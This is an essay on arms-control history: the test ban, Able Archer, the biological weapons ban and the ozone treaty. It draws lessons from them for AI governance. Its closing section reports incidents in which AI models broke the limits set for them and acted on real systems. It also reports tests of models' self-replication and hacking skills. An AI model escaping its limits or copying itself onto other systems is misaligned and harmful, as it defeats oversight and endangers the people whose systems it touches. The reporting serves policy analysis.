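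In August 1962, two months before the crisis, the United States and Britain proposed a treaty covering the same three environments, and the Soviet Union rejected it. In July 1963, the Soviet Union accepted almost the same offer. The crisis is an obvious possible reason Khrushchev changed his mind.

Factors other than the Cuban missile crisis could also help explain the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty. The Soviet Union finished a long series of atmospheric tests in December 1962, so it had less to lose from a ban afterwards. Its quarrel with China, which opposed the ban, had also become public, and Khrushchev no longer had much reason to please Beijing. Chinese delegates were in Moscow in July 1963 for talks that broke down while the American envoy, Averell Harriman, was there negotiating the treaty. Kennedy hoped to use the treaty against China too, and told Harriman to find out whether Khrushchev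 would help stop the Chinese from getting a bomb. Khrushchev showed no interest. China never signed the treaty and tested its first bomb in October 1964.

Public protest explains the treaty's contents better than its timing. In 1954, radioactive fallout from an American test in the Pacific sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one man died. Scientists later found fallout in milk and children's teeth. The treaty banned the kind of testing that frightened parents but allowed the armed forces to keep testing underground. However, people had protested for years before the Cuban missile crisis without getting a treaty.

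The negotiators could also draw on earlier work. Formal test-ban talks had begun in October 1958, and experts from both sides had spent years arguing about what seismographs could detect. This is partly why the final negotiations in Moscow took less than two weeks. The Cuban missile crisis probably helps to explain why two leaders who had failed to agree in 1962 succeeded in 1963, but without the earlier talks they might have had no treaty ready to sign.

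Underground testing continued, and both countries carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. The Soviet Union also built missiles faster, going from a few dozen intercontinental missiles at the time of the crisis to about a thousand by 1969. Cuba was probably one of several reasons for this build-up. A Soviet diplomat, Vasily Kuznetsov, is said to have warned an American negotiator soon after the crisis that the United States would never be able to do this to his country again. Khrushchev seems to have learned from the crisis that nuclear war was too close, while many of his colleagues learned that the weaker side has to back down. Those colleagues removed him from power in October 1964.

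### The exercise that may have frightened Moscow

Able Archer was a yearly exercise in which NATO headquarters rehearsed the procedures for using nuclear weapons. In 1983 it took place from 7 to 11 November, when tensions between the Soviet Union and the West were already high. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. The United States was about to deploy new medium-range missiles in Western Europe, and the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, was running a project called RYaN to detect preparations for a surprise nuclear attack.

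During the exercise, some Soviet forces went on alert. According to *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015), American intelligence recorded that helicopters moved nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them, and that from 4 to 10 November the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, stopped all flights except intelligence missions. The pact probably did this to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. Leonard Perroots, an American air force general in Europe, saw signs of the alert and decided not to raise his own side's readiness in response.

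The President's Daily Brief did not mention the exercise or the Soviet reaction while the exercise was going on. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British, reported that Moscow was afraid. When the British passed on his warning, some American officials suspected them of using it to get President Reagan to soften his rhetoric and delay the new missiles.

In May 1984, the American intelligence agencies stated in the Director of Central Intelligence's *Implications of Recent Soviet Military-Political Activities* (1984) that they believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict". They had found no general preparation for war and no tone of fear in Soviet diplomatic messages, and they explained Soviet talk of war mainly as propaganda to turn Western voters against the new missiles. But they admitted that they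 did not know how the Soviets interpreted American exercises, partly because nobody had compared in detail what the two sides' forces were doing at the same time. Without that comparison, analysts could easily mistake a Soviet reaction for an unprovoked show of strength.

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders who advise the president, reviewed the episode in 1990, using hundreds of documents and more than 75 interviews. It called the 1984 estimates "overconfident" and concluded that the United States might have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". Jones and colleagues quote the board as blaming the assumption that, because Americans knew they would not start a war, the Kremlin would know it too. Jervis had found that the British made the same mistake about their own navy before 1914.

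### Was there a war scare at all?

The historian Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), thinks the first assessment was closer to the truth. He points out that nearly every account of Soviet panic relies on Gordievsky, who remembered urgent telegrams that nobody has found in the archives. Miles looked at records from across the former Warsaw Pact. An East German military report described the exercise's script in advance and explained that the nuclear part did not reflect NATO's real view of the situation. RYaN was still a research project in computer analysis, so the KGB could hardly have relied on it for a warning. Its list of 292 indicators, which ranged from full car parks in Washington to the mass slaughter of livestock, was not final until 1986.

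Soviet leaders did not act as if they were afraid either. The Politburo had held an emergency meeting over the Korean airliner, but at its first meeting after Able Archer it discussed only domestic business. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a member, later said the matter had never come to his attention. On 26 September, when a satellite system wrongly reported a mass launch of American missiles, the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, dismissed the alarm at once, and the General Staff accepted his judgement. Miles argues that commanders who expected an attack would have questioned Petrov's judgement. He also says that the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, the same day the exercise moved on to nuclear weapons.

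Some evidence goes against his argument. In February 2021, after his article appeared, the National Security Archive's *Able Archer War Scare "Potentially Disastrous"* announced the release of a memorandum Perroots had written in 1989. According to the Archive, intercepted signals showed that the alert of one Soviet air army "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". The Archive had also found at least four features of the 1983 exercise that earlier exercises lacked, which makes it harder to call the 1983 exercise routine.

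Both accounts could be partly right. Soviet commanders near the German border may have prepared for the worst while the Politburo talked about the economy. That would have been dangerous, because nervous pilots with nuclear bombs can make mistakes. But Soviet leaders would have learned nothing from a scare they did not know about. If the episode led to cooperation, it would have done so by changing minds in Washington.

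### What changed Reagan's mind?

Reagan's diary shows that he was thinking about nuclear war before the exercise began. In his *Diary Entry* for 10 October 1983, he wrote that *The Day After*, a television film in which a nuclear war destroys Lawrence, Kansas, had left him "greatly depressed", and that the country had to do everything possible to have a deterrent and to prevent nuclear war. On 18 November he called a briefing on America's own nuclear war plan "a most sobering experience". But in the same entry he dismissed the film as "anti-nuke" propaganda and planned to say that it showed why his policies should continue. After a December briefing on Soviet plans for a long nuclear war, he wished that "pacifist loud talkers" could see the evidence.

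Fear of nuclear war therefore did not turn Reagan against building weapons. In the entry of 18 November, however, he took a new view of the Soviets, writing that they were "so paranoid about being attacked" that, without being soft on them, Washington ought to tell them nobody intended to attack. Reassurance might stop a rival who arms out of fear, but it will not stop one who arms for conquest. In the invented race described earlier, a leader who believes the rival is arming out of fear thinks it more likely to hold back.

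Other leaders encouraged Reagan's idea that the Soviets feared the United States. He recorded that the president of Yugoslavia, a former ambassador in Moscow, told him over lunch on 1 February 1984 that the Soviets were insecure and "genuinely frightened of us". On 14 June, after a letter from the new Soviet leader, Konstantin Chernenko, Reagan wrote that "maybe they are scared of us & think we are a threat", and that he wanted to discuss it face to face. Less than a month earlier, the intelligence agencies had told him that the Soviets were not afraid of an imminent war. The CIA's director, William Casey, sent a more worrying memorandum dated 19 June, and Reagan called the events it described "really scary", but by then he already half believed that the Soviets were afraid. This episode fits Yarhi-Milo's finding that leaders trust personal impressions over intelligence estimates.

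In a conciliatory speech on 16 January 1984, Reagan said that the United States and the Soviet Union had a common interest in avoiding war and reducing arms. He imagined an American couple and a Soviet couple sheltering from the rain together and finding they had much in common. The political scientist Beth Fischer argued in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) that the speech marked a real change of policy, brought about by the film, the briefing and Able Archer.

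There are good reasons to doubt that the change was so sudden. Reagan was about to run for re-election, and he wrote in his diary that he wanted to reassure "the eggheads & our European friends" that he did not plan to blow up the world. His secretary of state, George Shultz, had been pressing for talks since early 1983. Reagan had also disliked nuclear weapons for years, and in 1981 he proposed that both sides give up all their land-based medium-range missiles. The events of autumn 1983 probably strengthened an inclination he already had.

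### Waiting for Gorbachev

Even if the scare did make Reagan more willing to cooperate, he had no Soviet partner to cooperate with. Twelve days after Able Archer ended, as new American missiles began to arrive in West Germany, Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks on medium-range missiles. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, was dying, and his successor, Konstantin Chernenko, died after thirteen months in office. Reagan discussed a new offer with his negotiator, Paul Nitze, in January 1984 and met the Soviet foreign minister that autumn, but TIME's *Holding Their Ground* (1984) reported no breakthroughs.

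Talks resumed in March 1985, the month Gorbachev took power. In December 1987 he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two-thirds of them Soviet. The terms were close to those Reagan had proposed in 1981, which the Soviet Union had rejected.

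Since the American terms had changed so little, most of the explanation has to come from the Soviet side. Hawks point out that Moscow had more reason to bargain once there were American missiles in Europe that it wanted removed. Gorbachev also wanted to spend less on weapons and rebuild a failing economy. Neither motive came from Able Archer. The Chernobyl reactor explosion in April 1986 may have influenced him more than Able Archer did, and he later spoke of it as a lesson in what a nuclear war would do.

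Reagan's change still mattered. His defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, tended to see every Soviet concession as a trick, and a president who shared that view might have rejected the concessions Gorbachev offered. The scare may have made Reagan more willing to cooperate, but he had no willing partner until Gorbachev took power.

### Do leaders need a warning shot?

The argument is plausible because a crisis like Cuba frightens both leaders at once, and each can see that the other is frightened. A report may convince only one government, and in the invented race a single convinced leader changed nothing. A crisis also exposes particular faults, such as slow telegrams, which officials can then fix, and it makes concessions easier to defend at home. The American Senate approved the test ban by 80 votes to 19.

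Surviving a crisis can also make people less careful. Suppose a leader thinks it equally likely that crises of a certain kind are dangerous, with a one-in-three chance of ending in disaster, or fairly safe, with a 2 percent chance. If one passes without disaster, the leader should, by Bayes' rule, lower the probability that they are dangerous from 50 percent to about 40 percent. That probability should rise only if the leader also learns that the escape was narrow, and leaders often don't learn this until much later. Kennedy never knew about the cruise missiles near Guantanamo. American officials removed every mention of the Soviet reaction to Able Archer from the version of the 1984 estimate that the State Department shared with NATO allies.

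Several close calls led to no agreement. In October 1961 American and Soviet tanks faced each other in Berlin, and two days after the standoff ended the Soviet Union set off the largest nuclear explosion in history. In November 1979 a training programme made American computers show a mass Soviet attack, but relations kept getting worse. India and Pakistan fought in the mountains of Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons, and were close to war again within three years. Leaders have also made agreements without a recent scare. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the first limits on long-range missiles and missile defences in 1972, nearly ten years after the Cuban missile crisis. Leaders can therefore cooperate without a near-disaster, although one probably does improve the chances of an agreement when both sides already have some reason to want it.

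The fear does not last long. Kennedy was dead within thirteen months of the Cuban Missile Crisis, Khrushchev was out of office within two years, and their successors did not share the experience. The agreements have lasted longer. The test ban is still in force, the hotline survives in a modern form, and the INF Treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of cheating.

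Leaders could easily learn less from an AI accident than Kennedy and Khrushchev learned from the Cuban missile crisis. Both men knew whose missiles were in Cuba, but if an AI system damaged hospitals or power grids in several countries, governments might spend months arguing over whether a rival had ordered it. The company or government responsible might also hide how close the accident had come to being worse, and the accident might be too large to recover from.

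Some people think a warning shot is needed because governments may do nothing without one. They may be right, but what governments can do after a warning shot depends a good deal on what diplomats and scientists have done beforehand. Khrushchev could agree to a test ban so quickly in July 1963 because the Americans and the British had offered him nearly the same treaty the summer before.

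## When did an expert assessment lead to a treaty?

Kennedy and Khrushchev came close to war before they signed a nuclear test ban that experts had been discussing for years. Two other treaties were reached without such a crisis. In 1972 more than a hundred governments signed a ban on biological weapons, and in 1987 two dozen agreed to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In each case experts had studied the danger and an American president had taken their advice, so these treaties are the best evidence that an assessment can lead to an agreement. But the experts also told each president that the United States would lose little, or would even gain, by acting alone.

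### The 1969 review

American troops were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and the government expected more criticism of its chemical and biological weapons. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) gives this expectation as the main reason the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, recommended a review on 30 April 1969. *National Security Study Memorandum 59* (Kissinger, 1969) passed on President Nixon's order for a review and set a deadline of 5 September. According to the document summaries in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, the Defense Department was late with its part, and the agencies did not finish until November.

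Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had been interested in biological weapons since 1963, when he worked for the US arms control agency and toured Fort Detrick, the army laboratory that developed them. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview he gave at 94, he recalled asking a colonel there why the army made anthrax spores. The colonel answered that they would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson thought this was an excellent reason not to make them, and asked his interviewer to imagine hydrogen bombs at a dollar apiece. Since most countries could not afford nuclear weapons, he thought the United States would be foolish to introduce a strategic weapon that anyone could buy.

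The Franck Report of 1945 appealed to a danger that America and Russia shared. Meselson's argument was about keeping America's advantage, which probably made it easier for officials who worried about relative gains to accept.

Meselson could also reach the president through Kissinger, a friend from Harvard. When they ran into each other at Boston airport after Nixon's election, Kissinger asked what he should do about "your thing", and Meselson offered to write him some papers. Meselson also gave him *The Andromeda Strain*, Michael Crichton's novel about a deadly organism from space. By Meselson's account, Kissinger passed it to Nixon and later said it had made a big impression. That account would fit Yarhi-Milo's finding about vivid evidence, but Meselson was remembering events from half a century earlier, and Wampler notes that neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentions the decision in his memoirs.

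Other outsiders gave similar advice. Slater (1969), the president of the Salk Institute, wrote to Kissinger about a meeting of 29 scientists, lawyers and disarmament experts that July. They had concluded that biological weapons added nothing to the nuclear deterrent. They were also interested in a suggestion from James Russell Wiggins, a former ambassador to the United Nations, that the United States give up the weapons unilaterally and reserve the right to answer a biological attack by other means. In October Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, urged Kissinger to end the offensive programme and destroy the stocks.

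### A weapon the United States could do without

The agencies had reached much the same view. Staff of the National Security Council summarised the review for a meeting on 30 October. They wrote that a small amount of a biological agent could infect hundreds of square miles, but that nobody could reliably predict its effects or confine them to the target. Retaliating with germs would also be slow, because the United States would need time to notice an attack and strike back, and the enemy's population would then take time to fall ill. The staff concluded that lethal biological agents had "no clearly defined military utility". Every agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted to keep only defensive research.

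The minutes of that meeting, the National Security Council's *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969), show how little the participants knew about the Soviet Union. Kissinger asked about secret Soviet use of biological weapons, and Edward Proctor of the CIA replied that the agency had no information on Soviet plans. Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, speaking for the Joint Chiefs, wanted to keep a full capability. He suggested that an agent causing a week or more of high fever might help capture an island. He also warned that if a strict nuclear arms agreement were signed, the United States might face a strong Soviet biological force with nothing to match it. But he acknowledged that the country had no militarily significant quantity of lethal agents.

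Vannoy said that without on-site inspections, Washington had "zero capability" to tell whether another country could produce the weapons, and Proctor agreed. A similar problem had held up a full nuclear test ban for years. It mattered much less this time because the United States was going to give up the weapons whether or not Moscow did. William Cargo of the State Department observed that verification would be less of an issue if the United States limited itself to research. His colleague Richard Pedersen added that after a unilateral decision, they could support a treaty for whatever they got out of it. This corresponds to the row in the invented race described earlier where restraint is always better, so a leader does not need to trust the rival.

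On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) limited the American programme to defensive research, though it allowed work on offensive methods where necessary to plan a defence. It also committed the government to supporting the aims of a treaty Britain had drafted that summer.

In the same memorandum, Nixon kept a stockpile of chemical weapons to deter others and to retaliate, though he promised that the United States would not use them first. Officials thought nerve gas might be useful in a European war, and they believed that the Soviet-led alliance had more of it than NATO did. Governments did not sign a treaty abolishing chemical weapons until 1993. The comparison with biological weapons isn't perfect, because American intelligence knew more about the Soviet chemical program than the biological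 one. Still, both decisions followed the same review, and Nixon gave up only the weapons his advisers thought useless.

Domestic politics mattered too. According to Wampler, Nixon had Kissinger tell the White House staff the next day that President Johnson could not have achieved this, and thought it would give "our house liberals something to think about". In a telephone transcript kept with Slater's letter, Kissinger told Meselson that his paper had been useful because it showed people inside and outside the government working together.

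A dispute over toxins soon followed. Toxins are poisons made by living things, though chemists can sometimes copy them. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep them, and Laird would have allowed those made by chemists. Meselson wrote another paper, full of technical detail, in which he quoted a newspaper editorial's question about how the president could renounce nerve gas only to accept botulism. In February 1970 Nixon banned the military from having any toxins, however they were made. Meselson says Kissinger told him that the section on the president's credibility was the only part that mattered to Nixon.

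Harvard Magazine's *A celebration of Matthew Meselson* (2018) reports that Ashton Carter, a former US defence secretary, credited Meselson more than anyone else with the Biological Weapons Convention. This is probably too generous, at least about Nixon's decision in November 1969 to end the offensive programme. Laird, DuBridge and the State Department all favoured ending it, and Nixon might well have done so without Meselson. Meselson's influence is easier to see in the decision on toxins, where the government was divided.

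### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union at first wanted a single treaty on chemical and biological weapons, but in 1971 it accepted a separate one on biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons and has no inspectors. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

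As Moscow signed the treaty, it was beginning a huge expansion of its own biological weapons programme, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. The Guardian's 2001 obituary of the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik dates the creation of Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that served as cover for the programme, to 1973. In 1974 Pasechnik accepted an offer to run a new laboratory with an unlimited budget and 400 staff, and he understood its purpose only after it was running. Elsewhere in the programme, the Soviet military developed virulent strains of smallpox as a weapon and mass-produced the virus (Chas, 2022).

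The West's one strong clue was an anthrax outbreak that killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in April 1979. Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak* describes how the authorities seized doctors' records and blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected a weapons laboratory, and the CIA asked Meselson to help assess the explanations. As late as 1988 he considered the Soviet story plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led a team to the city, and they confirmed that the anthrax had come from a military laboratory.

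Pasechnik defected to Britain in October 1989, seventeen years after the signing. The Federation of American Scientists writes that he revealed a programme ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated.

Only the first three of the five steps from warning to agreement had therefore succeeded, and only in Washington, although the convention makes it look as if all five had. Soviet leaders did not come to prefer restraint, and the two sides had no terms that either could verify. Some Soviet officials also suspected that the Americans were cheating too. Wampler points out that the United States continued secret defensive research and that the CIA kept a small illegal stock of agents, including 100 grams of anthrax. But the stock came to light only in 1975, when Biopreparat already existed, so it can at most help explain why the Soviets continued.

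Soviet cheating harmed the United States less than it might have because, as the review had noted, America did not rely on biological weapons to deter anyone. A government that gave up something it did rely on could not safely be wrong about its rival for seventeen years.

Governments later tried to add inspections. In July 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement because it doubted that the agreement would catch cheats and worried about protecting its defensive research and companies' secrets. Meselson blames the American drug industry's trade association, which he says opposed visits to factories without asking its members. After the United States had left the talks, Roy Vagelos, the head of the drug company Merck, told Meselson that he would have welcomed the visits, though that is only one executive's opinion.

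### The ozone layer

In 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, published a hypothesis that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy ozone, the gas that shields life from most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. CFCs were then used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. They are so stable that they drift intact into the upper atmosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone, more people would get skin cancer and cataracts.

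The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but international talks moved slowly. Meanwhile, the US National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of how much of the ozone layer CFCs would eventually destroy, from about 16.5 percent in 1979 to between 2 and 4 percent in 1984. In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that set no limits on CFCs.

Two months later Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone over their station at Halley Bay was about 40 percent lower than in earlier years. No model had predicted this, and scientists did not yet know the cause. In 1986 the US space agency NASA organised a large international assessment with the World Meteorological Organization, the UN Environment Programme and others. The roughly 150 scientists who contributed found that the amount of the two main CFCs in the air had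 almost doubled in ten years. They predicted an average ozone loss of about 9 percent by the second half of the 21st century if emissions stayed at their 1980 level.

Nine percent was little more than half of the 1979 estimate, which had not led to a treaty, so the size of the predicted harm cannot explain the timing. Edward Parson's history of the negotiations, *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), gives much of the credit to the breadth of the 1986 assessment. Before that assessment, governments could cite whichever national study suited them. Peter Haas, whose theory of expert networks was discussed earlier, used ozone as one of his main examples.

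Historians disagree about how the Antarctic findings affected the negotiations. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, maintained in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that delegates deliberately set the findings aside because nobody could explain them. Karen Litfin, in *Ozone Discourses* (1994), thought the ozone hole had made everyone take the worst forecasts more seriously. I think Litfin's account more likely describes how people react to such news, though this is hard to prove.

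### What did the cure cost?

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that without controls on CFCs, there would be more than 150 million extra cases of skin cancer and more than 3 million extra deaths among Americans alive at the time or born by 2075. The agency assumed that global CFC use would keep growing for decades, so sceptics could fairly question the totals.

Reagan's cabinet split in the spring of 1987. EPA head Lee Thomas and Secretary of State George Shultz wanted deep cuts, but Interior Secretary Donald Hodel and some White House officials resisted. Newspapers reported that Hodel preferred "personal protection", meaning hats, sunglasses and sun cream, although he said he had only wanted the president to see a range of options. Benedick recalls that an analysis by the president's Council of Economic Advisers helped to settle the argument. The economists found that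 the value of preventing deaths from skin cancer far exceeded the cost of controls, using either the EPA's cost figures or the industry's. In June Reagan chose the stronger position. Doctors had removed a skin cancer from his nose in 1985, which may have made the danger more vivid to him, but no document shows that it affected his choice.

The EPA published fuller figures in 1988, after the treaty was signed. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein used them in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007):

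| American policy | Benefits to the United States | Costs to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Joining the Montreal Protocol | $3,575 billion | $21 billion |
| Making the same cuts alone | $1,373 billion | $21 billion |

Even if the EPA had overstated the benefits tenfold, the United States would have gained more than six dollars for every dollar it spent cutting CFCs without other countries. Reagan, like Nixon, had good reason to act whatever other countries did. The treaty more than doubled the benefit, because CFCs damage the ozone layer worldwide no matter which country emits them.

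Companies also changed their position. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, said in 1986 that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. American producers already faced possible new rules at home and preferred rules that would also bind their European competitors. DuPont could also expect to earn more from the substitutes than from CFCs, which were cheap and easy to make.

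On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. It required industrial countries to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. Developing countries got ten extra years, and the Soviet Union won permission to count factories it was still building. Members also agreed to restrict trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. In 1990, after scientists had shown that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole, governments turned the cuts into a complete phase-out and set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for it. China and India then joined.

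Cheating is also much easier to detect than it was with Biopreparat, because CFCs end up in air that anyone can sample. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, although no government admitted to producing it. A second team traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell soon afterwards.

Experts contributed more to the ozone treaty than to the ban on biological weapons. Everyone knew that germs could kill, but without Molina and Rowland nobody would have known that hairspray could harm the atmosphere. Their warning was necessary, but the treaty came thirteen years later, when governments also had reason to think that fixing the problem would be cheap.

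### Why was climate change harder?

Climate change shows that even the most authoritative assessments may not produce a strong treaty. Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988, the year after the Montreal Protocol was signed. It published six major assessments between 1990 and 2023, and government delegates approve the summaries line by line, so their leaders cannot easily claim to have been left out. Most heads of government say they accept the findings. Yet global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60 percent higher than in 1990. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it.

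The expected price was very different for the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set binding emissions limits for industrial countries. Sunstein quotes estimates by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer that it would cost the United States $325 billion and bring it $12 billion in benefits. Many economists now think such studies badly understated the harm from warming, and Kyoto's defenders valued it as a first step toward later action. But American politicians expected it to be expensive. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that would seriously harm the economy or that set no limits for developing countries, and the United States never ratified the protocol.

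A few dozen companies made CFCs, and they could sell something else. Fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy, and in the 1990s the alternatives cost far more. The price of solar panels fell by more than 80 percent in the 2010s, and many countries now install them because they are cheap, with or without a treaty.

Ozone loss and global warming also differ in whom they harm. Skin cancer threatened pale-skinned people in rich countries, which also made and used most of the CFCs. Much of the worst harm from warming will fall on poor countries and people not yet born, who have little influence over the American and Chinese governments. Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta found a similar pattern in a 1994 study of negotiations over ozone and acid rain. Countries usually pushed for strict rules if they suffered badly from the pollution and could reduce it cheaply, while those with less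 to gain and higher costs held back.

Lobbying was itself partly a result of the cost, so it is not a fully separate explanation for the difference. Oil and coal companies spent decades casting doubt on climate science. CFC makers attacked the ozone hypothesis in much the same way during the 1970s, but they stopped when they saw a future in substitutes.

### The treaties that never happened

Researchers usually study treaties that exist, which can make expert assessments look more powerful than they are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments face 100 international dangers, that experts assess 90 of them, and that 10 of the dangers lead to treaties. If 9 of those 10 treaties had an assessment behind them, a historian who studied only the treaties might conclude that assessments had caused them. But the share of dangers that led to a treaty would be 10 percent both with an assessment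 (9 out of 90) and without one (1 out of 10).

Expert assessments that did not bring about a treaty are harder to find because they are rarely commemorated. In 1980 the United States and Canada set up joint groups of scientists to study acid rain, much of it caused by pollution drifting north from American power stations. By 1983 the American and Canadian members could not agree on what the evidence implied for emissions. The two governments did not sign an agreement until 1991, after Congress had passed limits for domestic reasons. The 1969 assessment of chemical weapons also failed to bring about a treaty.

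The biological weapons and ozone cases show that leaders can act on an expert assessment without first living through a disaster. They do not show how an assessment affects leaders when restraint requires a large sacrifice, because the president did not expect one in either case. Two cases are also too few to separate the experts' influence from the effect of the sacrifice being small, since the experts themselves told the president that it would be.

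The staff of Nixon's review told him that a weapon nobody could control was of little use to the United States, rather than trying to frighten him with what germs could do to the world. Assessors could depart from the usual warning about AI in a similar way, by pointing out that a system's own operators might be unable to control it. A leader who accepted this would see less to gain from winning the AI race. But the Soviet leadership knew just as well that germs were hard to control, and it still built Biopreparat.

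## What do current assessments tell leaders about advanced AI?

Nixon's staff warned him that the United States might be unable to control its own biological weapons. In March 2026, American intelligence agencies gave a similar warning about AI, but it was one sentence in a long list of threats. Most of their other sentences about AI concerned hackers, China and the battlefield.

### One sentence about control

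ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) covers threats to the United States "primarily during the next year" and gives AI about a page. A one-year horizon suits terrorist plots better than an AI danger that many experts expect in the 2030s.

Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, presented the assessment to the Senate's intelligence committee on 18 March (Gabbard, 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*). Her written statement (ODNI, 2026) contains eight sentences on AI. Three are about cyberattacks, two mention China, one is about weapons and targeting, and one is about AI's rapid advance. In the other, she called it critical for humans to stay in control of how AI is used and of "machines that may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people".

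Gabbard said that AI would "likely" accelerate cyber threats, and ODNI's scale assigns "likely" a fixed range of probability. Her warning about control used only "may", which isn't on the scale. She was much more exact about things her agencies can count, such as the missiles threatening the American homeland, which she said would grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035.

She called China the "most capable competitor" in AI and said it aimed to displace the United States as the global leader by 2030. But she added that using AI on a large scale would be risky even if China overtook the United States, which nearly describes a shared danger. Later in the statement she said President Trump's talks with Xi Jinping had led to progress "where there are mutual interests", but she did not mention AI as one of them.

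Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, notes that the 2026 assessment was the first in the annual series with its own section on technology. She reads it as an account of geopolitical competition and expects it to renew Congress's interest in chip factories and AI investment. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won’t Be Won by the Best Model* also treats the assessment as a reason to ask whether Washington is acting urgently enough. Neither article presents the assessment as an argument for talking to Beijing.

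News coverage can make an assessment sound more like a warning about a rival than it was. Gabbard's statement gives one example of an AI-assisted crime, an August 2025 extortion campaign against hospitals, emergency services and other targets. It attributes the campaign only to "cyber actors", but Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) describes the same operation as run by China. The article also shows that the agencies worried in 2024 about faked content and surveillance by authoritarian governments, whereas their 2026 assessment barely mentions disinformation.

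Intelligence chiefs spoke more strongly later in the year, mostly about rivals. On 30 June the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, compared advanced AI to nuclear weapons, according to *Giám đốc CIA ví AI tiên tiến như “vũ khí hạt nhân”*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh that draws on AFP. He concluded that the United States had to move quickly because its adversaries were. In October Gabbard's successor, Jay Clayton, told CNBC that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea all had significant technical capability and that "we need to stay ahead of them". He was speaking after a series of break-ins by swarms of AI agents had led some industry leaders to suggest slowing down, according to Frudd (2026) in *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage*.

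No National Intelligence Estimate on AI is public, so the agencies may have written more about loss of control in secret. Some members of Congress seem to want the agencies to write more about it. A proposed amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June would require descriptions of what AI systems can do, including "model autonomy" and "strategic deception". But its stated purpose is to guide intelligence collection, procurement and national strategy for "competition" in advanced AI.

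### What scientists and testers found

The second International AI Safety Report, which more than a hundred experts led by Yoshua Bengio published in February 2026, discusses loss of control separately from other risks. The experts judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control permanently, but were improving in relevant ways, such as working for longer without help. They did not estimate the probability of losing control because researchers disagree too much about it. They were more confident about misuse. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon.

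The judgement about current systems soon needed qualifying. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes several incidents that came to light in July and August 2026, in which AI models broke through the limits set for them and acted against real computer systems. Its sources include reports by OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, and an article about a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3. These incidents were not permanent loss of control, since people were able to investigate them afterwards. But American and Chinese developers had similar problems within weeks of each other, as one would expect if the danger is shared.

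In its December 2025 overview, the AI Security Institute reported that models could complete about half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from just over 10 percent in early 2024. Their success rate on tests of the skills they would need to copy themselves to other computers rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025, though in simplified conditions. The institute also found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested.

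In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had solved 73 percent of its expert-level hacking tasks, none of which any model could do a year earlier. In three of ten attempts, the model also completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The simulation had no active defenders, so the institute could not say how the model would do against a well-protected target. The results show precisely what the model did in a test, but they don't measure how likely a catastrophe is. They also apply equally whether the attacker is a criminal, a foreign army or an AI system acting on its own.

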